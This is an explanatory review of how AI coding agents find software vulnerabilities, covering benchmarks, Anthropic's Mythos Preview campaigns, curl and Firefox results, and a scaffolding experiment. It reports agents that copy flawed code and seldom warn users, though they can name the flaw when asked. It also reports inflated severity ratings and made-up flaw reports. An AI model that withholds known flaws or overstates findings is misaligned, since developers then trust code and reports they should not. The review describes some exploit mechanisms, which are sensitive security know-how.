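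The headline figure of 28 per cent also depends on how hard the researchers made the projects. They chose later projects to fit the abilities of the agents under test, because projects that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help to compare them. When they built easy, medium and hard versions of the same 30 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44 per cent of its attempts at the easy versions and 13 per cent at the hard ones. The headline figure is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often they repair real software.

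### Flaws that agents name only when asked

All the agents so far were told to look for flaws. Developers usually ask coding agents to write code, and one might expect an agent that knows about a flaw to mention it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

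The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each project had similar code elsewhere. In one version of the project, that similar code contained the necessary safety check, such as a test that data fits in the reserved space, and in the other version it did not. The researchers then tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the original flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed in 91 per cent of attempts when the similar code had the check and in 42 per cent when it did not. Averaged over five models, the gap was 35 percentage points. A general reminder to follow good security practice narrowed the gap for every model but did not close it.

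The agents rarely warned their users about the flaws they had copied. An automatic judge read the agent's final message for each flawed piece of code. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about the flaw in 11.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The researchers then asked three of the agents, in the same conversation, to review the code they had just written and say whether it contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact flaw in 64.2 per cent of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8 per cent. General warnings and unrelated bugs did not count. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way, and about three quarters of the answers cited the similar flawed code elsewhere in the project.

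So in most cases a one-line request was enough for the agents to recognise a flaw that they had neither avoided nor mentioned. The review rates are far higher than the recall figures for whole repositories, but the task is much easier. The agent had to judge only its own few lines, had already read the code around them, and did not have to decide where to look. Sun and colleagues also asked only about code that contained the flaw, so an agent that answered every such request with a list of possible bugs would score well too. The experiment did not measure how often these agents would have reported flaws in sound code.

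## How have agents found thousands of new flaws if they miss so many known ones?

The number of flaws a search finds depends on how many exist as well as on how good the searcher is. An agent that finds 10 per cent of the flaws in 1,000 programs, each with 100 flaws, would report 10,000 and miss 90,000. In the large searches of 2026, Anthropic and others ran agents thousands of times over widely used software and counted any flaw they found.

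Tests on known flaws are harder in one respect, because an agent usually gets credit only for one particular flaw. Suppose a program contains 40 flaws, and a run has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding each of them. The agent would succeed in 2 per cent of runs if only one particular flaw counted, but in 55 per cent if any of the 40 counted (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

### Opus 4.6 with standard tools

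In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects. They ran the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with current versions of the projects, ordinary command-line utilities, and security tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no instructions for using the tools and no scaffold that supplied special knowledge of how to find flaws.

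The team searched only for memory corruption, which a sanitizer can confirm. Anthropic studied flaws in program logic in a separate experiment. Opus 4.6 reviewed the crashes it had produced, merged duplicates and ranked what remained. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher then validated each of the 500 flaws. The count therefore probably includes few false alarms, but nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

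The model sometimes changed its approach when it got stuck. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files, it tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but found nothing. It then read the history of changes, found one related to security, and looked for other places that called the same function without the same protection. One of them let it crash the program. In CGIF, an image library, it noticed that the code assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original, so it built an image that broke this assumption and caused an out-of-bounds write. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues argue that a fuzzer could run every line of that code and still miss the flaw, because it appears only after a very specific sequence of operations.

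Anthropic then searched the Firefox browser for flaws with help from its maker, Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first had Opus 4.6 reproduce old Firefox CVEs. The model reproduced a high share, but those CVEs may have been in its training data, so Anthropic had it search the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages and can be analysed separately from the rest of the browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. While people were checking and filing that report, it found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

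In two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and filed 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic later wrote that all 112 reports were real bugs. Precision was therefore 100 per cent if every real bug counts, and about 20 per cent if only security flaws do.

### One agent per file

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partner organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, set out how Anthropic's own searches worked:

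1. The researchers start a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, that holds the program and its source code.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet may get 5.
3. A separate copy of Claude Code starts on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. Its prompt is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
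4. The agent reads code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it. It reports either that there is no bug or a bug with a proof of concept.
5. Another Mythos Preview agent receives the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes bugs that would affect almost nobody.
6. Professional reviewers check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

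About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If there were about 40 findings, that is one for every 25 runs, at less than $500 per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000.

The most serious OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash the machine. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that the other computer has acknowledged. A malicious acknowledgement can make the code delete the only entry in this list and then write through a null pointer when it tries to add a new one. This happens only if the acknowledged range starts both below one number and above a larger one. An attacker can make this happen by choosing a start far enough from both numbers, because the numbers wrap around at a limit and the code never checked that the start was plausible.

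The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### How little scaffold there was

The claim that the agents had no scaffold is accurate only for the prompts, which were short and contained no security procedure. In February the agent had debuggers and fuzzers, and its search was limited to flaws that a crash can prove. In the Firefox work it had what the team calls a task verifier, a trusted tool that lets an agent check whether its output achieves the goal and keep trying until it succeeds.

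The Mythos Preview searches also ranked the files, assigned one agent to each and used a separate agent to check the reports. DeepSec, the scanner described earlier, has much the same structure. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, says Anthropic's design is very close to what AISLE and others in the field have built.

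Glasswing's partners had still more help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, lists skills that the company and its partners wrote, a scaffold that maps the code and runs scanning agents, and a tool that identifies likely targets for attack. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, used Glasswing's scaffold with Mythos 5, a later model. It left the scaffold unchanged and wrote only simple prompts, but based each scan on the project's threat model, a description of which attacks the project is meant to resist. In *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the foundation reported few false alarms.

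Most of these parts determine where an agent looks and which of its reports are kept, and few contain advice on how to recognise a flaw. The campaigns are good evidence that strong models need little such advice when they can run the program, get a clear signal of success and make many attempts. The tests on known flaws gave agents fewer of these advantages. VulnGym's agents could not run the program, and Priyanshu and colleagues limited agents to 15 commands per task. The campaigns were not controlled experiments, so they cannot show how much the file ranking or the checking agent helped.

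### How many reports held up

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 candidate flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, using figures compiled by Echo, a software supply chain company. The November counts on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) cover all Claude models.

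| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The 90.8 per cent figure may not apply to the other 21,119 candidates. Echo pointed out that the reviewed ones were probably not a random sample. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview rated 27 per cent of all its candidates as high or critical, but about nine in ten of the reviewed ones had such a rating, because Anthropic prioritises severe findings. Lower-rated candidates may be wrong more often.

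Later reviews have not shown a drop in quality. Between May and November the firms reviewed 4,476 more candidates and upheld 96 per cent of them, though they still prioritised severe findings. Even if only one in five of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, the total would exceed 12,000.

A bigger problem is what counts as a "real" flaw. Anthropic's count of upheld findings includes flaws that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers will not fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. More than 60 per cent of the reports that maintainers had received by November came to them directly, without an outside check.

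In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the claims with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. He counted 202 repaired findings and 247 withdrawn or duplicate ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure for true positives (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A withdrawal is weak evidence of a false alarm, since somebody else may have repaired the flaw first, as happened with 18 of the findings he could examine. His other complaint, that the dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws when the ledger listed 202, is harder to dismiss.

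The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. Of the flaws Anthropic had made public by May, 27 had CVE numbers, and Help Net Security compared the model's ratings with those from independent scorers and maintainers.

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers changed 14 of the 27 ratings, and 13 of those had been too high. In Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, the model described a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such requirements depend on how people deploy the software and are hard to see in the code.

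The sample is small, but Garrity's larger one gives a similar result. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent of them that way. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The difference may arise because contractors see much the same evidence as the model, while maintainers also know how people use their program.

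Companies have repaired many more flaws in their own code than volunteers have in open-source projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls this representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May. One partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. No outside body has checked these totals, and "security issues" may be a broader category than vulnerabilities. But Amodei's number includes only issues that Anthropic thought worth fixing, so false alarms should inflate it less than they would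 a count of candidate flaws.

### What curl's maintainers accepted

The best-documented outside check comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos Preview scan of the code that he received on 6 May. The person who ran the scan used several agents to read files in parallel and mapped curl's past CVEs to look for similar flaws. The scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

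Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, and that it was not meaningfully better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But those tools had already found the easier flaws. In the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl, about a dozen of them for published CVEs. Stenberg also thinks AI tools in general are significantly better than traditional analysers.

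In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was wrong and suggested a fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 91 per cent of the reports described a real defect, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability by curl's standards. The second figure was lower partly because the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for a low-severity flaw. The difference between a real defect and a vulnerability probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's 94 per cent and curl's experience.

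### How much the searches missed

The number of flaws a search finds, its yield, equals the number present multiplied by recall. Anthropic's yield alone therefore isn't enough to calculate its recall. Suppose 18,000 of the 23,019 candidates from May were real. If the agents found half of all the flaws in those projects, there were 36,000 in total. If they found a tenth, there were 180,000. Everything Anthropic has published is consistent with either total.

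Later searches of the same code give a rough idea of how many flaws an agent missed. After Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Mozilla found and fixed 271 more in a later version while testing Mythos Preview. If all 271 were already there when Opus 4.6 searched, it found 22 of 293, or 7.5 per cent. The true figure could be higher if programmers added some of the flaws between the two searches, or if the second search covered more of the browser. It could also be lower, because Mythos Preview will have missed some flaws too. The estimate falls within the 2 to 23 per cent that agents scored in most tests on known flaws.

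The number of curl vulnerabilities for 2026 rose from 30 in late May, including 12 awaiting publication, to 81 by November. If half of the 51 later ones were in the code on 6 May, the Mythos Preview scan found one out of at least 26, or less than 4 per cent. That figure compares a single scan with months of work by many people using many tools, and nearly all the flaws were minor. Five weeks after the scan, 18 vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

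An empty scan is also weak evidence that code has no flaws. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports, and within days the maintainers had accepted six as low-severity CVEs. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a use-after-free that the maintainers rated high severity. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Unless someone had introduced the flaw in the previous three weeks, the August scans had missed it too.

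### Better models or more searching

The jump in findings in 2026 could come from stronger models or from more money spent on searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In one test, Anthropic gave models known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview built a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so twice.

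The evidence on discovery is less clear. The number of high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much more searching. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, though the corrections by maintainers cast doubt on its judgement of severity.

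Anthropic has published one comparison with a fixed number of runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview caused 595, at least twice as many per run. But Fort puts the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so for the same budget it could find only slightly more crashes, or even fewer.

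The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in June. His blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The post offers no test of his own, and the crash comparison is some evidence against him. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws. Anthropic now publishes details once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, and by November maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported.

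Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* contains the test that sceptics cite most often. AISLE took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the relevant code, gave it to eight small, cheap models with no tools and asked each a single question. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the units of text that models process), found a FreeBSD flaw that lets an outsider take over a machine running a network file service. Only one, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain behind the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another declared that code robust.

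AISLE sells a competing system and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, so its choice of test suits its business. The test also starts at the lowest rung of the ladder described earlier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models finding such flaws in a whole codebase on their own.

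AISLE also ran a version of the pair test described earlier, showing six of the models the flawed and the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. The models reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired function, often with made-up arguments, and only GPT-OSS-120b judged both versions correctly every time.

AISLE later built a simple scanner that runs small models over an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with the smallest model, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs it found. This partly answers the objection, because nobody had to choose the function in advance, but somebody still has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

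## How much do a better prompt and a map of the code add, and for which models?

The scanner vendors compared whole systems, which differ in many parts at once, so their results can't show which part of a scaffold helps. Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the scanner fixed and changed only the agent's starting information, testing four models with eight versions of it. All four found more flaws with a detailed security prompt than with a minimal one. Adding a map of the code to the detailed prompt raised the count for the weakest model and lowered it for the other three. The researchers conclude that scaffolding helps weaker models more. They may well be right, but their cost figures and the differences between runs leave the size of each effect very uncertain.

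### From a pattern scan to a confirmed flaw

The experiment used DeepSec, the open-source scanner described earlier. Its maker is Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* recommends the scanner for applications and services rather than libraries, and estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of its findings are false. The researchers' target was a service of this kind, which they call Conduit to hide its identity. It is a gateway, written in TypeScript, that passes applications' requests on to the companies that host language models. A report went through five steps:

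1. The pattern scan picks out files with text that often accompanies flaws, such as calls that run a command or fetch a web address. In Conduit there were about 150.
2. The agent investigates these files. It may read code but not run it, and it labels each problem as a security flaw or an ordinary bug and gives it a severity.
3. In revalidation, the same model must construct a concrete attack or name the safeguard that prevents one. Only reports that it upholds go further.
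4. The researchers group the reports by root cause, so a run gets credit for each flaw only once.
5. If a flaw is not yet on the researchers' list, a model from a different family checks the report against the source code. A proof of concept must then work on an isolated copy of the program.

DeepSec performs steps 1 to 3, and Galea Curmi and Wilde added the other two. A run's yield is the number of distinct security flaws that pass all five steps. Each flaw needs a working proof, so these counts are more trustworthy than a reviewer's opinion alone. Conduit's maintainers might still consider some of the flaws acceptable risks, or block them with a firewall or another defence outside the code.

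The flaws in Conduit, the program mentioned earlier, were unpublished at the time of the scan, so the models had no CVE record or repair commit to remember. Any memory of its public source code matters less here than in a test of recall, because the experiment compares each model with and without a map, and the model's memory is the same in both cases. There is also some outside evidence that the method finds genuine flaws. Its reports on other projects led to CVEs in Axios, a popular library for web requests, and in python-multipart, which processes uploaded forms.

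### Eight versions of the prompt

The minimal prompt is a few sentences instructing the agent to review source code for vulnerabilities without running anything, and to skip generated files.

The engineered prompt is several pages long. It tells the model to act as an expert who thinks like an attacker, defines the severity levels, lists about 27 categories of flaw and explains when a suspicious pattern is harmless. It also describes ways around access checks, such as exploiting code that confirms a user has logged in but not that the user owns the record. The medical-records service described earlier has this flaw.

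The other six versions keep the engineered prompt and add facts about the code. Ordinary programs extract these facts, so they don't depend on a model's judgement.

- CodeQL map: a call graph from the static analyser CodeQL, with hints about where an attacker's data enters, which operations are dangerous and which checks the code makes.
- Trailmark map: the same kind of information from Trailmark, a code-mapping library by the security company Trail of Bits.
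- Small map with a query tool: a shortened Trailmark map, plus a tool that lets the agent ask for more of it.
- Hints only: the entry points for data, the dangerous operations and the checks, without a call graph.
- Project documents: excerpts from documentation, settings and deployment files.
- Trailmark map and project documents together.

For the medical-records service, a map would show that visitors enter at the web address for a record, that the login check runs first, that `show_record` passes the record number to `fetch_record`, and that `fetch_record` queries the database. The agent would get the whole path without searching for it, but would still have to notice that no step checks whether the visitor owns the record.

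Trail of Bits' *Trailmark turns code into graphs* (2026) explains that such maps are useful because the danger of a piece of code depends on whether untrusted input can reach it, which a list of files or warnings doesn't show. Trailmark parses 17 languages into a graph that an agent or program can query for callers, callees and all the paths between two functions. Trail of Bits' examples are about deciding which parts of cryptographic libraries need better tests, so they give no detection rates.

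The CodeQL and Trailmark maps differ more than their descriptions suggest. On 32 matched batches of files, CodeQL supplied 702 distinct facts and Trailmark 280, with only 214 in common. CodeQL's facts covered 87.5 per cent of the candidate files, and Trailmark's covered 69.4 per cent. Even the CodeQL map is limited, because it traces data only within a function and relies on the call graph for connections between functions.

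### What each version found

The four models were Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model from Google; GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model; Composer-2.5, a cheap but strong model from the coding-tool company Cursor; and GPT-5.5. The table shows the average yield of two runs, with the average cost per run in brackets.

| What the agent received | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-5.1 | Composer-2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
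| Minimal prompt | 13.0 ($0.12) | 30.5 ($13.3) | 72.5 ($6.4) | 80.0 ($99.7) |
| Engineered prompt | 21.0 ($0.22) | 71.5 ($70.8) | 91.5 ($19.9) | 86.5 ($108.2) |
| Engineered, CodeQL map | 25.5 ($0.25) | 42.0 ($24.1) | 87.0 ($5.1) | 80.0 ($107.3) |
| Engineered, Trailmark map | 23.0 ($0.29) | 40.5 ($13.5) | 73.5 ($6.8) | 91.0 ($119.5) |
| Engineered, small map and query tool | 17.0 ($0.65) | 35.0 ($15.2) | 71.0 ($6.7) | 77.5 ($118.1) |
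| Engineered, hints only | 18.0 ($0.26) | 35.5 ($13.0) | 67.0 ($6.6) | 86.0 ($114.4) |
| Engineered, project documents | 17.5 ($0.25) | 31.5 ($13.3) | 69.0 ($6.7) | 84.0 ($110.6) |
| Engineered, Trailmark map and documents | 22.5 ($0.27) | 32.0 ($14.7) | 77.5 ($6.8) | 83.5 ($111.3) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde chose the CodeQL map as their main condition in advance, and their headline result compares it with the minimal prompt. The yield rose by 96 per cent for Gemma, 38 per cent for GLM and 20 per cent for Composer, and did not change for GPT-5.5. When they weighted the flaws by severity, from 5 points for a critical flaw to 2 for a low one, the gains were similar, at 86, 36, 20 and 2 per cent in the same order.

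As the researchers acknowledge, that comparison gives the agent a better prompt and a map at the same time. The engineered prompt alone accounts for the whole gain in three of the four models. Adding the CodeQL map to that prompt raised Gemma's yield by 4.5 flaws but lowered Composer's by 4.5, GPT-5.5's by 6.5 and GLM's by 29.5. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a code map helps models in general.

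The steady decline in percentage gains from Gemma to GPT-5.5 is also less striking in absolute numbers. Gemma, GLM and Composer gained similar numbers of flaws (12.5, 11.5 and 14.5), and the percentages fall mainly because the starting yields rise from 13.0 to 72.5. Only GPT-5.5 gained none. It isn't clear that GPT-5.5 was the most capable of the four at this task, since Composer found more flaws with the engineered prompt at less than a fifth of the cost.

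The two runs differ enough to change some of these conclusions. The table shows both runs for the three most important versions.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16, 10 | 19, 23 | 26, 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36, 25 | 81, 62 | 29, 55 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74, 71 | 93, 90 | 90, 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88, 72 | 91, 82 | 78, 82 |

With the minimal prompt, the number of flaws Gemma and GLM found changed by about a third between runs. With the CodeQL map, GLM's count nearly doubled from the first run to the second. GLM's average gain over the minimal prompt comes entirely from the second run. In the first, it found 29 flaws with the prompt and map and 36 with the minimal prompt. GPT-5.5 showed no average change because it found ten fewer flaws in one run and ten more in the other.

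The engineered prompt's advantage is more consistent. For every model except GPT-5.5, both runs with it beat both runs with the minimal prompt. This is modest evidence for any one model, because if the two prompts were equally good, both engineered-prompt runs would still come out ahead by chance one time in six.

### Did the engineered prompt lead to longer searches?

The run costs suggest that some of the engineered prompt's effect came from more searching. GLM found 2.3 times as many flaws with it as with the minimal prompt, but each run cost 5.3 times as much. Composer found 1.3 times as many at 3.1 times the cost, and Gemma found 62 per cent more at 83 per cent higher cost. For GPT-5.5, the number of flaws found and the cost both rose by only 8 or 9 per cent.

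A prompt that asks for a thorough, open-ended review could easily work partly by making an agent read more files before it stops. A user might get the same benefit by running the minimal prompt several times. For the price of one GLM run with the engineered prompt, a team could run the minimal prompt five times, but the experiment did not test how many flaws those five runs would find together.

The prompt cannot be the only reason for the higher cost, because all six versions with added facts contain the same engineered prompt and cost less to run. GLM's runs with added facts cost between $13 and $24, compared with $70.8 for the prompt alone, and Composer's cost between $5 and $7, compared with $19.9. The yields fell too. When the only addition was excerpts from Conduit's documents and settings files, GLM's yield dropped from 71.5 to 31.5 and Composer's from 91.5 to 69.0, both close to their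 yields with the minimal prompt.

Perhaps any block of ready-made facts leads these agents to stop early, as if part of the work were already done. Or the runs with the engineered prompt alone may have differed in some other way, since Galea Curmi and Wilde took those results from their separate comparison of 24 configurations and did not rerun them alongside the other versions. This second explanation seems likelier, because the drop was large whatever the added text contained, and a few pages of documentation should not cut GLM's yield by more than half. Differences in billing may also contribute, since the researchers used providers' charges for some models and estimates for others.

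For GLM and Composer, the engineered prompt's advantage over the versions with added facts is hard to interpret. The minimal prompt is a fairer comparison for these two models because it cost about the same. With the prompt and CodeQL map together, Composer found 14.5 more flaws than with the minimal prompt, for slightly less money. The other five additions changed Composer's yield by between −5.5 and +5.0 flaws, which is within the usual variation between runs.

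The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemma are easier to interpret, because each model cost about the same with the engineered prompt alone as with the CodeQL map. Nothing in the experiment made much difference to GPT-5.5, which averaged 80.0 flaws with the minimal prompt, 86.5 with the engineered prompt and 83.7 across the six versions with added facts. Gemma found 8 more flaws with the engineered prompt than with the minimal one, and another 4.5 when given the CodeQL map.

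### False reports and kinds of flaw

A higher yield is less useful if a maintainer has to read many more false reports to get it. The engineered prompt lowered the false-report rate for three models but roughly doubled it for GLM.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.3% | 20.8% | 32.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.3% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
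| Composer-2.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 5.3% |

Gemma was the only model that found more flaws with the CodeQL map added than with the engineered prompt alone. The map helped it find 4.5 more real flaws, but its rates imply that false reports also rose, from about 5 or 6 per run to about 12 or 13. The smaller Trailmark map gave a better tradeoff, with 2 more real flaws than the prompt alone and no noticeable rise in false reports.

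GLM may have become more willing to report problems without becoming better at recognising them. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) demonstrates this effect by changing only the text around the code, for eight models and code in three languages. Recall and false-positive rates rose and fell together, while precision stayed flat. The engineered prompt, which lists dozens of things that could be wrong, might have a similar influence. But greater willingness doesn't fully explain GLM's change, because it also found 41 more real flaws per run.

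These false-report rates cover only the reports each model kept after rechecking them, so they depend partly on how strict the recheck was. A strict recheck can also discard real flaws.

Maps of the code changed which flaws the agents found as well as how many. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe a general pattern in which agents given a call graph reported fewer secrets written to log files and more server-side request forgery. This makes sense, since a leaked secret is often visible in a single line, while finding request forgery requires tracing an address from a visitor's request to the code that fetches it.

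GPT-5.5 also reported more ordinary bugs with added facts. It confirmed about 26 per run with either prompt alone, 33.5 with the CodeQL map and 40 with the Trailmark map, and all six additions raised the count above that of either prompt alone. The other three models also confirmed more ordinary bugs with the CodeQL map than with the minimal prompt. A team that wants to fix all defects, exploitable or not, would get more from a map than you would expect from the security figures.

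### The same map on C and C++ code

Conduit is one program in one language, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment on the 21 CyberGym cases described earlier, in which the agent is told which file contains the flaw. The table shows how many flaws each model found.

| Model | Without CodeQL map | With CodeQL map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 4 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
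| Composer-2.5 | 17 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

All four models did slightly better with the map. Gemma and GPT-5.5 each gained one case, and GLM and Composer each gained two, but gains this small could easily be chance. The weaker models did not gain more than the stronger ones. Composer had little room to improve, since it had already found 17 of the 21.

Galea Curmi and Wilde call the version without a map the "base harness", a term they use elsewhere for DeepSec with its engineered prompt. If they mean the same here, the test isolates the effect of the map, and its result conflicts with the Conduit result, where adding the map to the engineered prompt lowered three models' yields. That would be another reason to doubt that the map harmed GLM and Composer. These CyberGym flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of some of them,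 and a map could help the model recall them by naming the functions involved.

### Why a strong model might gain little

A strong model may work out the map for itself by reading the function that receives a request, then finding and reading the functions it calls. A list of the same connections would then add nothing new. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that the weaker models' reviews were shallow and ended early, so those models may never have traced the connections. Alternatively, a map may supply useful facts but also add irrelevant ones to the prompt, so that the model pays less attention to the code that matters. Researchers often call this dilution.

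The version with a query tool gives some evidence that strong models don't need the map. GPT-5.5 used the tool in all 70 batches that offered it, for a total of 259 calls, but its yield did not rise. It evidently looked for this kind of information and could get enough of it without the tool. Gemma used the tool in only 6 of 64 batches, and mostly ignored it or called it incorrectly. GLM used it in 55 of 70 batches but tended to request broad summaries. If a small model needs facts about the code, putting them in the prompt is safer than relying on the model to query for them.

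Research on other tasks also suggests that strong models need less scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested coding agents on machine-learning competitions. Letting the model explore files and run its own code made by far the largest difference. Once it could do that, a simple agent working in one long session matched or beat four elaborate open-source scaffolds with every frontier model tested. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in both this experiment and the DeepSec one, where an elaborate scaffold was ahead by a margin within the statistical uncertainty.

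General descriptions of a project seem to help coding agents little. Developers often put these in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents on programming tasks and found that the files always raised the cost and number of steps but didn't significantly change the success rate. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), two frontier agents gained nothing from either receiving the whole file or looking up parts of it on demand, because they failed through poor implementation, not ignorance of the project. The excerpts from Conduit's documents didn't help much either. These were programming tasks, though, and a security flaw may depend on a rule that only the documentation states.

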